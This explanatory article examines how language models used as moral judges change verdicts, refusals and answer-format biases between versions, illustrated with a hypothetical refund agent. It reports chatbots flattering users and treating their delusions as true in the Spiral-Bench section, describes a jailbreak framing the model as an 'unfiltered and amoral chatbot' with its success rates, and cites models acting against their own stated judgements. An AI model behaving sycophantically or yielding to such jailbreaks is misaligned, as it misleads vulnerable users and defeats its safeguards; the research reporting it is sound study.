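# Changes in AI moral judgements between model versions, and their effect on systems that rely on them

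## Language models as moral judges, and what a new version can change

A language model works as a moral judge when another program prompts it to judge whether an action is acceptable and then acts on the answer. Suppose a retailer uses an AI agent, a language model that can operate other software, to handle customer refunds. Before each step, such as opening a customer's purchase history or turning down a claim, the agent sends a description of the step to a second language model, which returns a score from 0 (wholly unacceptable) to 10 (wholly acceptable). The agent proceeds if the score is 6 or higher; otherwise it stops and passes the case to a member of staff.

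The second model is the judge. Its decision on one step is a verdict, the 6 is a threshold, and the stream of verdicts that reaches the agent is the ethical signal. The agent's code doesn't specify what is fair to a customer. That comes only from the signal, so if the judge starts to score the same steps differently, the agent behaves differently even though nobody has changed it.

One reason to put the question to a separate model is that a model's conduct can differ from its judgement. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) describes how a model may call an action wrong when asked as an observer, and then take that action when it is itself the agent in the same situation. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar likewise hold in *Beyond Verdicts*, a survey of 69 papers on the moral competence of language models, that the models' moral understanding far exceeds their moral behaviour. The judge need not be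 a language model. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) defines a moral judge as a partial function (one that need not return a value for every input) that evaluates whether an agent's action in a given state is morally permissible, and notes that a person or a group of people could fill the role.

Language models sometimes return no value because they decline to answer. A model's refusal boundary separates the requests it answers from those it declines, and it differs from model to model. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) put 20 moral dilemmas to ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. With its reasoning switched off, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused two veterinary dilemmas on every one of several thousand attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna answered both every time. In the refund system,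 a refusal leaves the program without the score it expects, so the programmer has to decide beforehand how the program will respond. If it treats a missing score as zero, the agent stops, but if it treats the missing score as a temporary error and carries on, the agent runs unchecked on exactly the cases that the judge declined.

The threshold also concentrates the risk on cases that score close to it. Losing one point puts a step that scores 6 below the threshold, but a step that scores 9 can lose two and still pass. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) measured a similar effect on a non-moral task, judging answers to questions. Each additional 0.1 of margin in favour of the judge's original choice roughly halved the odds that an altered prompt would flip the verdict. In Huang's moral dilemmas, too, changes of wording moved the answers most where a model was close to undecided,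 and hardly at all where it leaned strongly one way.

### What a version number covers

A version is one release within a model family. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, for example, are two versions in the line that Anthropic's *Models overview* lists as "opus". A program chooses its version by putting a model identifier in each request. Some identifiers refer to a snapshot, which is a version that the provider commits to keeping unchanged under that identifier. OpenAI's model page *GPT-6 Astra* describes snapshots as a way to "lock in a specific version". The others are aliases, which the provider can point at a newer version. "Chat Latest", in OpenAI's *Models*, is an alias for the latest Instant model in ChatGPT.

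If the refund system calls its judge by an alias, the provider decides when the judge changes. A 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Models overview* said that aliases usually moved to a new snapshot within a week of its release, and recommended specific versions for production systems. OpenAI's *API Overview* tells developers to expect changes in behaviour between snapshots, and advises them to run their own evaluations and to pin the version, which means calling one exact version instead of an alias.

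The form of a model's name is a poor guide to whether it is an alias or a snapshot. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias that resolves to the most recent dated snapshot of that version, while `claude-sonnet-4-6` is itself a snapshot, although the names have the same form. Anthropic dropped dates from its identifiers with the 4.6 generation, so a developer who learned the older convention could easily mistake the new names for aliases.

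Even a true snapshot keeps only part of the system fixed. At least five layers contribute to each verdict. The table lists them for a judge that the retailer calls through a provider's API, the interface programs use to send requests to a model.

| Layer | Its part in the refund example | Who can change it | Does a snapshot hold it still? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | The numbers, learned in training, that turn the description of a step into a score | Provider | Yes |
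| System prompt | Standing instructions that precede every request, such as the scoring scale and the shop's refund policy | Developer | No |
| Reasoning setting | How much working the model writes out before it gives a score | Developer, or the provider through a default | No |
| Safety filters | Separate classifiers that can block a request or an answer | Provider | No |
| Serving software | Routes each request and draws the words of the answer | Provider | No |

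Anthropic states that it does not update the weights or configuration behind an existing model identifier. The request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change, however, and these changes occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. On this account, a developer who sees a change in behaviour under the same identifier should suspect the infrastructure first.

The filters that help set the refusal boundary are separate from the model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* describes two models with the same capabilities, of which only Fable 5 has safety classifiers. OpenAI's classifiers for cyber and biology misuse evaluate an answer while the model is producing it. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*, they can pause the answer while a larger model reviews the conversation, and withhold it if it fails the review. A refund case will seldom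 trigger such a filter, but a judge that screens the steps of a security-testing agent is far more likely to. The provider can also change the filter without issuing a new version number.

When Fable 5 declines a request, Anthropic returns the refusal as a successful response that names the classifier responsible, so software that checks only for errors will miss it. The developer can also arrange for another Claude model to answer instead. This is convenient for a chatbot, but in the refund system it would mean that some scores came from a different model than the one for which the retailer chose its threshold.

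An AI product's answers can change even when the model's weights stay the same, as a case from coding shows. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, reported that its answers had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the product: a lower default for reasoning effort, a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning, and a system-prompt instruction to write less. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no visible problem with the instruction, but a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop on one of them. The API was unaffected, so a retailer that calls its judge directly and controls its own system prompt would have avoided all three changes, while one that gets its verdicts through a finished product would have been exposed to them.

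Changing the model version can also force a change in settings. Huang ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, 4.6 and 5 with reasoning switched off, but according to Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5.5 does not accept the setting that switches it off. A pipeline that has always run its judge without reasoning therefore cannot move to Sonnet 5.5 without changing that setting too.

### Flip rate and four sources of disagreement

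The usual measure of change is the flip rate, the share of cases whose verdict differs between two runs or two versions. Anyone reporting it needs to state what counts as a different verdict. If the retailer replays 200 stored refund steps through its old judge and a new one, the score might change on 90 of them but cross the threshold on only 14. The flip rate would then be 45% for scores but 7% for decisions to proceed, which determine what the agent does.

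The overall approval rate can hide all of this. If seven of those 14 steps change from "proceed" to "stop" and the other seven change the opposite way, the approval rate stays the same. Refusals need their own category in the count, because leaving them out removes the cases on which the new judge has stopped giving verdicts.

If a single refund step scored 7 last month and scores 5 today, a new version is one of four possible causes. The easiest to rule out is rerun noise, the disagreement between repeated runs of the same version on the same input. A language model normally draws each word of its answer at random from a weighted list, so repeated runs can differ. Turning the randomness down to zero does not remove all of this variation. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found an average flip rate of 6.4% on identical inputs at that setting, in a non-moral task where the judge compared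 two chatbots' answers.

Somebody may also have reworded the question. "Is it acceptable to turn down this claim?" and "Is it wrong to turn down this claim?" ought to get opposite answers, but Huang found models that often answered no to both. A setting may also have changed. In Huang's tests, switching on Claude Sonnet 4.5's reasoning reduced its bias towards "no" by 0.70 on a scale where 1 is the largest possible bias. Requesting reasoning doesn't guarantee it, either. At low effort, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did no reasoning on 96.5% of calls. A changed version is the natural explanation only when the wording and settings match and the difference is larger than reruns produce.

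Separating these causes mostly requires changing one thing at a time and comparing each version with itself as well as with the other. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) takes this approach on a non-moral judging task, counting only the disagreement between two judge setups that exceeds what each setup shows on a rerun. Algebra shows why this subtraction works. Suppose the old version approves a given step with probability p, the new version approves it with probability q, and runs are independent. Two runs of the old version then disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), two runs of the new version with probability 2q(1 − q), and one run of each with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Subtracting the average of the two rerun figures from the cross-version figure leaves (p − q)².

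That remainder is zero when the new version makes no difference, no matter how noisy the judge is. It is also small for changes that a retailer would care about. If the chance of approval falls from 0.9 to 0.7, the remainder is only 0.04, and detecting it above the noise takes many cases or repeats.

Drift is a change in verdicts or refusals on identical inputs, over time or between versions, that exceeds rerun noise. Silent drift is drift that occurs under an unchanged model identifier and without notice from the provider. One possible source is a change in the layers outside the weights, such as filters and serving software. Reruns on a single afternoon cannot detect silent drift because these layers are the same for every run. Huang therefore compared answers to identical moral prompts sent on different dates. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer 98.8% of the time after two weeks, while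 GPT-5.6 Luna did so only 85.6% of the time after three to fourteen days. Huang attributes the lower figure largely to rerun noise, because Luna's answers already varied a good deal from run to run.

The model's effect is harder to isolate in comparisons across providers. When *Behind Aggregate Scores* replaced its main judge, GPT-4.1, with Claude and Gemini models, the provider code and generation settings also changed, so the comparison tested the whole judge implementation rather than the model alone.

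### Reproducibility and correctness

When two versions of a model disagree on a moral judgement, it is seldom as clear which one is wrong as it would be in arithmetic. Suppose a customer asks for a refund three days after the deadline and mentions a death in the family. The old version scores the option "decline, and do not mention that managers can make exceptions" at 7, and the new version scores it at 5. Some people will see leaving out the exceptions as ordinary business practice, and others will find it shabby. Anyone can count such changes, but whether this one is an improvement depends on whether customers should be told about exceptions, which the retailer may never have decided.

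Snoswell and colleagues think that most research evaluates models' moral judgements in the wrong way. Of the 69 papers in their survey, 52 scored models against some reference answer, often the majority view of paid online workers, and only ten asked whether a verdict was reasonable. They argue that where reasonable people disagree, someone has to combine many opinions into one "true" answer, and different methods give different results, with no way to settle which method is right. This problem would remain even if the workers were representative. They would ask instead whether a model's verdicts fall within an acceptable range, whether it can give adequate reasons for them, whether it treats similar cases alike, and whether its mistakes are reasonable.

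They do allow for extreme cases, and a judge of refunds will meet some. If the agent proposes to send a customer's refund to a different account and tell the customer they have been paid, a score of 8 is an error whichever version produced it. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) similarly separates clear cases from ambiguous ones for judges that label an agent's behaviour safe or unsafe under a written policy. When rewording the policy flipped a verdict, 53% to 72% of the flips, depending on the model, involved an ambiguous case or a rewording that was only nearly equivalent. Another 18% to 43% involved clear cases where the policy's meaning had not changed. Those flips are errors, because two opposite labels for the same clear case cannot both be right.

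Reproducibility and correctness are therefore separate questions. A judge that scores every step 10 has a flip rate of zero but is useless. Two judges can also each be perfectly consistent and still disagree with each other. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) raises this possibility for non-moral evaluation, where its two judges preferred the same answer on 22 of 29 questions. *Behind Aggregate Scores* acknowledges that it measures how much verdicts change but cannot tell which setup is more accurate, because it has almost no agreed answers to check against.

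A model can become a better judge but a worse component of the system that uses it. For example, a new version might rank refund steps more sensibly than the old one but score nearly all of them a point lower. If the agent using those scores still requires a 6 to proceed, it will send steps that used to score exactly 6 to staff, including many that were fine, until someone changes the threshold.

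## The same model name tested months apart: GPT-4 in 2023 and ChatGPT-5 in 2025

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) was an early measurement of change between versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT in 2023. It compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of each model, using the same prompts and with the randomness set close to zero. The models are long out of date, and the study did not use them as moral judges. But two of its eight tasks tested whether a model answers at all when a question is sensitive or asks for an opinion, which a model must do to serve as a moral judge.

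For the first of these tasks, the researchers compiled 100 prompts that a model is not supposed to answer directly, and manually labelled each response as an answer or a refusal. They also sent the prompts inside a jailbreak, a text meant to get around a model's safety training, which told the model to play an unfiltered and amoral chatbot. The opinion task used 1,506 multiple-choice questions from public polls.

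| Share of questions answered | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive questions | 21% | 5% | 2% | 8% |
| Sensitive questions inside a jailbreak | 78% | 31% | 100% | 96% |
| Opinion-poll questions | 97.6% | 22.1% | Almost all | Almost all |

What GPT-4 refused to answer changed a lot in three months. GPT-3.5 may have changed in the opposite direction on the plain sensitive questions, but the difference is six prompts out of 100, which could plausibly be random variation between runs. The fall in GPT-4's answers to opinion questions is far too large to be explained that way. When asked whether the United States would become less important in the world, the March version picked an option, while the June version replied that as an AI it had no personal opinions. A refund judge whose question read like a poll question could have scored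 nearly every step in March and fewer than a quarter in June.

The wording of refusals changed as well. In an example from Chen and colleagues, GPT-4's refusal in March was a paragraph explaining why it would not answer, and in June it was a one-line apology. Its average response to the sensitive questions shrank from more than 600 characters to about 140. When instructed not to say "sorry" or "as an AI model", it complied on 74% of these questions in March and 19% in June. If staff at the retailer rely on the judge's explanation to review a stopped case, such an update would leave them without one. A program that recognises refusals by a stock phrase will also count them differently after the update.

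Small changes in format can do as much damage. In another test, the prompt asked for a yes or no in square brackets, and GPT-4's compliance fell from 99.5% to 0.5%. The June version still used the brackets but capitalised the first letter of the answer. A program that checks the judge's output for an exact match with "[yes]" would then lose almost every verdict, even if the verdicts themselves had not changed.

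GPT-3.5 kept answering the opinion questions, so its answers can be compared one by one, and 27% of them changed between March and June. Chen and colleagues also ran each version twice. Answers differed between runs on 2.8% of the questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Subtracting the average of these two rates, 4.9%, leaves about 22 percentage points that variation between runs does not explain. This is the closest the study comes to a flip rate for moral verdicts, though the poll questions cover many topics besides morals. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls the two rerun rates the closest published counterpart to a null test, which compares two samples from the same model and should find no difference. Kaplan also points out that Chen and colleagues never state how small a change they could have detected.

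### Changed behaviour and lost ability

Public attention went instead to the paper's test on prime numbers. In the first version of the paper, GPT-4 correctly identified 97.6% of 500 primes in March and 2.4% in June, and Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* opened with those figures. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, objected that this confused capability with behaviour. A model's capability is what it can do, and its behaviour is what it does with a particular prompt. Capability comes mostly from pre-training, which takes months and which developers do not repeat for an existing model. They regularly and cheaply adjust behaviour through fine-tuning, which can bring out a capability or suppress it.

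Narayanan and Kapoor's example was the prime-number test. All 500 test numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. They tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always called them prime, while the June version nearly always called them composite. They argued that neither version could do the task and that only the default guess had changed. The March version listed the divisors it needed to check, then gave an answer without doing the divisions.

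Chen and colleagues then added 500 composites of their own, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%. This doesn't rebut Narayanan and Kapoor, because the two sets of composites differ. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out every number with a factor below 30, whereas Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from all the composites between 1,000 and 20,000. About two thirds of those end in an even digit or a 5, so a model that called a number composite only if it ended in one of those digits would score about 84% on the enlarged test, as GPT-4 did in March. This doesn't prove that GPT-4 was guessing, and Chen and colleagues found mostly sound reasoning in the eight March answers they inspected, but the score isn't evidence that GPT-4 had an ability it later lost.

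The June version did stop following the instruction to think step by step, a change that Narayanan and Kapoor reproduced. The average answer on the prime-number test fell from 638 characters to about four.

The coding test separates behaviour from ability more clearly. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran and passed their tests exactly as the model returned them fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, because the June version wrapped its code in formatting marks. Once the researchers removed everything that was not code, 70% of the June programs passed, compared with 52% in March. GPT-4 had become better at programming, but a pipeline that ran its output directly would have broken.

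This objection largely doesn't apply to the refusal findings, because counting how many questions a model answers doesn't require judging whether the answers are correct or what the model could have done. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the behaviour changed, and warn that software built on these models may break when it does. Their doubt about how far the results generalise does apply, since 100 sensitive questions are a small sample and a different prompt might have recovered many of the missing opinions. That possibility is little help to the retailer, whose prompt is fixed until somebody notices the problem and rewrites it.

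### ChatGPT-5 in August and October 2025

Chen and colleagues picked two dated snapshots, so they knew which version had produced each answer, but a developer who calls an alias does not. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5 through the alias `gpt-5-chat-latest`, which OpenAI documented as pointing to the GPT-5 snapshot ChatGPT was using at the time. They compared their results from early October 2025 with another researcher's results from the same alias in mid-August. The model had shown roughly ten times as much negative behaviour as positive in August, but showed more positive than negative behaviour in October.

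The August results came from the original run of a benchmark for chatbots that encourage delusions. Paech (2025), in *Spiral-Bench*, had the language model Kimi K2 play a trusting user who is easily drawn into strange ideas. It talks to the chatbot under test for 20 turns. A judge model then identifies positive behaviours, such as contradicting the user and suggesting outside help, and negative ones, such as flattery and treating a delusion as true. Each instance gets a strength from 1 to 3, and the totals are averages per turn. Kirgis and colleagues, with Paech as a co-author, reused the design with 14 of the 30 opening messages. In one, a user who has slept for two hours reports that the lifts in the building keep stopping at the floor they were thinking of.

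These results measure how a chatbot treats a user, so they are only indirect evidence about a moral judge. The experiment's judge, a GPT-5 snapshot that graded the ChatGPT-5 conversations, was not the model whose behaviour reversed.

Different people ran the tests in August and October, so part of the reversal could come from the procedure. Spiral-Bench gives the judge several of the chatbot's turns at a time, whereas Kirgis and colleagues graded turns one at a time. Spiral-Bench also counts claims to be conscious as a ninth behaviour, which would add to the August negatives if the comparison included it. Kimi K2 wrote new replies in each run, so the conversations diverged after the opening message. Each model had only 14 conversations, so a few bad ones could move the average.

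ChatGPT-4o is the best check on this because it was tested in both runs. Its scores stayed about the same, while a general change in the grading or the simulated user should have moved them too. The check works better for negative behaviour than for positive. In October the human graders gave ChatGPT-4o 12.70 points of negative behaviour per turn and only 0.29 of positive, so its answers contained little for a judge to reward even if the judge had begun to give more credit for, say, mild disagreement. `chatgpt-4o-latest` was also an alias, so the model behind it may have changed between runs.

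The choice of grader is a less likely explanation. GPT-5 graded both runs, and two research assistants also gave scores for October, which agree with GPT-5's about the direction. Their scores make the October result look less extreme, with 5.05 points of positive behaviour per turn to 1.95 of negative, or about 2.6 to 1. No human graded the August conversations. The procedure may therefore explain some of the size of the reversal, but it could explain all of it only if it affected ChatGPT-5 strongly and ChatGPT-4o hardly at all.

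An update to ChatGPT's default model is a good candidate for the cause. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the 15 August version of the model with the 3 October update, which OpenAI had trained to respond better to people in distress. The share of answers that stayed within OpenAI's policy rose from 27.3% to 92.6% on difficult conversations with signs of delusion, psychosis or mania, and from 50.7% to 97.6% on conversations about emotional dependence. OpenAI used its own test cases and model graders, so these results are separate evidence that the model behind ChatGPT changed in the direction that Kirgis and colleagues observed. The timing is possible but tight, because the update was only starting to reach ChatGPT users on 3 October and the new tests date from early October.

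An earlier report is hard to reconcile with the August figure. When the benchmark came out, The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking* ranked "GPT-5" safest, with a score of 87 out of 100. A model with ten times as much negative behaviour as positive would be very unlikely to score that high. OpenAI sold `gpt-5` and `gpt-5-chat-latest` as separate models, and the ranking probably refers to `gpt-5`. If it refers to the chat model, the August figure is in doubt, and so is much of the reversal.

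### What an alias does to stored verdicts

Suppose the retailer had used `gpt-5-chat-latest` as its judge from August to October 2025 and stored the model's name beside each score. Every row in the log would carry the same name. If scores for turning down distressed customers had dropped in October, the retailer could not tell from the log whether the customers, the agent or the judge had changed.

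Dating each score would help only if the retailer knew when the alias had switched to a different model. The project page for *LLM Spirals of Delusion* describes the change as silent, which is partly right. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* announced the October update to ChatGPT users, but its API *Changelog* has no entry for the alias that month. To learn of the change from OpenAI, a developer therefore had to read the ChatGPT release notes and remember that the alias followed ChatGPT.

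OpenAI has since started to record these switches in its changelog. In 2026 it updated `gpt-5.2-chat-latest` on 10 February and `gpt-5.3-chat-latest` on 16 March. It released their successor, `chat-latest`, on 5 May and had updated it four times by 7 October. In each `chat-latest` entry, OpenAI recommends a different model for production use. It described the February update as making answers more measured in tone, and the one on 28 May as improving style and quality. Someone who runs a judge can't tell from descriptions like these whether a refund step that scored 6 will still score 6.

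OpenAI's safety report on *GPT-5.3 Instant* (2026) specifies that its results are for the version shipped on 26 February 2026, because OpenAI keeps changing its models. The retailer also has reasons to record which version it used. If it sets a new threshold from three months of stored scores, it may be averaging scores from two versions of the model, and the threshold may suit neither. If a customer complains in October about a decision made in August, staff who rerun the case are using a different model. If the new score is 4 and the logged score is 7, they might mistake the difference for an error in the original decision or for random variation between runs.

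Rerunning the case on the August model would settle the matter, but the retailer needs an identifier to call that model. OpenAI provides one for some products. When it moved the alias `gpt-realtime-mini` in January 2026, it told developers which dated snapshot to call if they needed the previous model. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Chat* page lists no dated snapshots, only `gpt-5-chat-latest`, which is now marked as deprecated, so the retailer has no identifier for the model that judged its August cases.

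## Moral dilemmas put to successive models: the Moral Machine and later tests

The Moral Machine is an online experiment in which people decide whom a driverless car should spare when its brakes fail and someone will die either way. Each dilemma has two outcomes, such as the death of two elderly pedestrians or of one young passenger. The dilemmas vary in nine ways, including the characters' ages, how many there are, whether they are people or animals, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. With enough answers, researchers can work out how much weight people give to each factor.

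In *Large-Scale Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, Ahmad and Takemoto (2024) put Moral Machine dilemmas to 52 language models, including successive versions of Claude, Gemini, Llama and Gemma. They compared each model with human respondents on nine preferences, such as sparing the young over the old. A model that spares the young in 75% of the dilemmas that set young against old, and the old in 25%, has a preference for youth of 0.5, the difference between the two shares. Ahmad and Takemoto calculated a model's overall distance from people by squaring the differences on the nine preferences, adding them up and taking the square root. A model that differed from people by 0.3 on every preference would therefore have a distance of 0.9.

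Newer versions did not move steadily closer to human answers. The distance from human answers was 1.1, 1.2 and 2.0 for three successive versions of Gemma 2B, a small model from Google, and 1.2, 0.9 and 1.0 for Claude Sonnet. The Llama and Gemini families did not get closer with every update either.

These models are all out of date. Most retailers that use a model to judge refunds also don't need it to agree with the public about car crashes. They need to know how much its preferences differ from one version to the next, and the distances to human answers only set limits on that. Two versions of Sonnet were 1.2 and 0.9 from human answers, so they must be at least 0.3 apart, and could be as much as 2.1 apart if they differ from people in opposite directions. The later update changed Sonnet's distance by only 0.1, but the versions before and after it could still be 1.9 apart.

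A model's closeness to human answers can depend on which moral questions it is asked. Ahmad and Takemoto found that larger open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, tended to be closer to people. But Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, found that models differed more from people as their capabilities increased. That study compared models with a nationally representative sample using moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns under headings such as care, fairness, loyalty and authority. A model could easily answer much as people do about whom a car should hit but differ from them on loyalty.

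### Values across generations, and ratings within an afternoon

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, measured values with survey questions instead of dilemmas. They sent 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and converted the answers into scores on ten basic values, such as security, tradition and benevolence. Because a model's answers varied between queries, they represented each model by a distribution of scores. In the GPT, Qwen and Llama families, later generations scored differently from earlier ones, and their scores varied less. Zhang and colleagues conclude that anyone reporting a model's values has to state the version.

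The evidence that the models' judgements shifted is stronger than the evidence that their spread narrowed. The GPT comparison starts with GPT-2, a 2019 model that OpenAI had not trained to follow instructions, so some of its spread may come from poor answers to survey questions. Among later models the spread rose and fell, from 0.099 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.116 for GPT-4o, 0.080 for GPT-4.1 and 0.150 for GPT-5. The distance from the average human respondent also had no steady trend across these four models, at 1.079, 0.952, 1.027 and 0.974 respectively. Qwen moved closer to the average respondent, from a distance of 0.909 for Qwen2.5-7B to 0.764 for Qwen3-8B.

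Political values can also change between versions. Hedrih (2025), in *ChatGPT is shifting rightwards politically*, describes a study in which ChatGPT's answers were consistently on the libertarian left, but newer versions were noticeably further to the right than older ones.

None of these averages predicts how a model will judge a particular refund. *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines* (Oliver, Crawley and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which models' scores on a questionnaire about abstract moral principles did not correlate with their ratings of concrete cases. For their own study, Oliver, Crawley and colleagues used concrete cases. They gave six models 90 short descriptions of wrongdoing, asked how wrong each act was on a five-point scale, and repeated the exercise five times. They concluded that moral profiles were mostly stable, both within and across models, which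 appears to be the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues concluded.

All five rounds took place within five hours, though, and the six models came from six developers, so the study never compared a model with its own successor. Oliver and colleagues measured how much a model's answers varied when the same test was rerun. A model can vary very little between reruns and still change a great deal at the next update.

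Some of the ratings were also much less stable than the overall conclusion suggests. The intraclass correlation measures how much of the variation in ratings comes from lasting differences between cases, with 1 as the maximum. It was 0.77 for GPT-4 and 0.51 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. For Gemini's ratings of disloyal acts it was only 0.05, so a ranking of those acts from a single run would mostly reflect noise. Comparing two Gemini versions on the same acts would have the same problem.

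Jotautaite, Phuong and colleagues (2025) tested leading models on real-world moral dilemmas in *From Stability to Inconsistency*. They found that the models had broadly similar values but gave unreliable individual answers. The unreliability matters more than the similarity for a pipeline, which acts on individual verdicts.

### Separating the judgement from the form of the answer

An update can change a model's answers to moral questions without changing what it favours. Suppose a Moral Machine test lists the two outcomes in random order, and an update makes a model pick whichever comes first. Age, number and the other features would no longer affect its choices, so all nine measured preferences would fall to zero. Its distance from human answers would also change, but only because of the order of the options.

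Huang designed a test that can separate these two kinds of change. It covers the 20 dilemmas and ten models mentioned earlier, with 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting and 1.35 million trials. In each dilemma, one option does harm or breaks a moral rule for the greater good, and the other follows the rule. Huang kept the stories the same and varied only the question.

The method is easiest to see with the refund judge. If the retailer asks, "Do you approve of turning down this claim? Answer yes or no", then "yes" endorses turning down the claim, but it is also a particular word and the option printed first. Any of the three could have produced the answer. Asking "Do you oppose turning down this claim?" makes "no" the endorsing answer, and printing "no or yes" swaps the positions. Here are invented results for one claim, with many runs of each form:

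| Question | Printed options | Judge answers "yes" | Judge endorses turning down the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you approve? | Yes or no | 25% | 25% |
| Do you approve? | No or yes | 35% | 35% |
| Do you oppose? | Yes or no | 5% | 95% |
| Do you oppose? | No or yes | 15% | 85% |

Let p₊ be the probability that the judge endorses turning down the claim when "yes" is the endorsing answer, and p₋ the probability when "no" is. Huang then calculates two quantities:

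z = p₊ + p₋ − 1

b = p₊ − p₋

Here z is the judge's leaning, from −1 (always against turning down the claim) to 1 (always in favour), and b is the pull of the answer format. A pull towards "no" lowers p₊ and raises p₋, so it tends to cancel out in their sum and shows up in their difference.

With "yes" printed first, z is 0.25 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.20 and b is 0.25 − 0.95 = −0.70. With "no" printed first, z is again 0.20, but b is 0.35 − 0.85 = −0.50. The average of the two b values, −0.60, is the pull of the word, and the minus sign means the pull is towards "no". Half the difference between them, −0.10, is the pull of the position, which slightly favours the option printed last. The judge leans slightly towards turning down the claim, but anyone who asked only the question in the top row would have concluded the opposite.

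Now suppose a new version has the same leaning, 0.20, but no pull towards either word or position. It endorses turning down the claim 60% of the time in all four forms. A retailer that had only used the top row would see the figure rise from 25% to 60% and might conclude that the new judge was harder on customers. The agent would turn down more claims, but the retailer could correct this by rewriting the question instead of finding a judge with different values.

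Huang's results suggest that such a change is possible between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. With "yes" printed first and reasoning off, Sonnet 4.5 had an average b of −0.91, the largest of any configuration. The word accounted for −0.70 of this and the position for −0.21. For Sonnet 5, b was +0.07 in one configuration and +0.12 in another. On a dilemma where a model leaned neither way, these averages would imply that, when asked whether it approved of the action, Sonnet 4.5 said yes about 5% of the time and Sonnet 5 about 55%. The figure for Sonnet 4.5 is less certain than most because Huang could not decode all of its answers, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

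### A bias that yes-or-no questions can hide

A model that favours "yes" may favour the word itself or may favour affirming whatever the question proposes, and reversing the question and the printed order does not separate the two. Huang therefore replaced "yes" and "no" with A and B, and varied which letter affirmed the proposal, which option came first, and whether the question asked about approving or opposing. If a model still tends to choose the affirming option, the cause cannot be the letter or its position.

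Sonnet 4.5 had no clear tendency of this kind, with a score of +0.04, indistinguishable from zero. GPT-5.6 Luna with reasoning off scored +0.42, the highest in the study. A model with that score and no leaning on a dilemma would endorse the action 71% of the time when asked whether it approved, and 29% when asked whether it opposed. The result held with other pairs of labels, such as 1 and 2, and at every reasoning setting Huang tried.

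But Luna looked almost unbiased when it answered yes or no, with a combined b of −0.08 and a word pull of −0.03. A tendency to affirm and a tendency to avoid the word "yes" can cancel each other out. An evaluator who used only yes-or-no questions would have ranked Luna among the best models and Sonnet 4.5 as the worst. If the retailer chose Luna on that evidence and later changed its answer labels to A and B, the change could introduce a bias that the retailer's tests had not detected.

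Sonnet 5 had the same tendency to affirm, at +0.26 and +0.32. The Sonnet line's bias had therefore changed from favouring "no" and the last option to affirming the question. A correction developed for Sonnet 4.5, such as treating a "no" as weak evidence, would be wrong for Sonnet 5.

Huang also modelled why these biases show up on some cases and not others. Let θ be the model's leaning on a dilemma, measured separately with numerical ratings, m the strength of the pull, and s how gradually the model's answers change from one side to the other as its leaning changes. The two probabilities are then

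p₊ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ + m)/s)) and p₋ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − m)/s)).

For a judge with m = 0.3 and s = 0.2, p₊ is 0.88 and p₋ is 0.27 on a borderline case with θ = 0.1, so the form of the question largely decides the answer. On a clear case with θ = 0.8, they are 0.996 and 0.92, and the same bias is barely noticeable. A developer who tests a judge only on clear cases can therefore miss a large bias.

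Gemini 3 Flash's combined b on yes-or-no questions was close to zero, but only three of the 18 dilemmas in the main analysis were close to its point of indecision. In the fitted model, the average is near zero because two large biases offset each other, one towards the word "no" and one towards the option printed first. GPT-5.4-mini also had a small average with reasoning off, but 17 of its 18 dilemmas were borderline, so its result is good evidence that the wording had little effect.

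Numerical scores were much less sensitive to the form of the question. Huang asked models to rate both courses of action in 24 ways, varying the scale, the wording and which end of the scale meant "acceptable". A model that rated turning down a claim at 7 out of 10 and paying it at 5 would have a leaning of 0.2. Leanings measured in these ways typically varied by 0.10 to 0.21, whereas the pulls in the two-option questions reached 0.9. On this evidence the retailer is right to ask for scores, but it cannot assume that two versions use the scale in the same way, because Huang measured only how consistent each model is with itself.

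Free-text answers also worked well. Huang asked models to state their decision in their own words and had other models classify the answers. Two classifiers from different families agreed on 99.3% of them, and never classified the same answer as favouring opposite courses. The leanings were close to those from the numerical ratings, with a typical correlation of 0.87. The drawback is that this method adds a second model to the pipeline, which the retailer would also have to monitor when versions change.

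All 20 dilemmas were well known and may have been in the models' training data. These effects could be larger or smaller for decisions about a refund or a request to delete a file.

### The trolley problem and a supposed turn to utilitarianism

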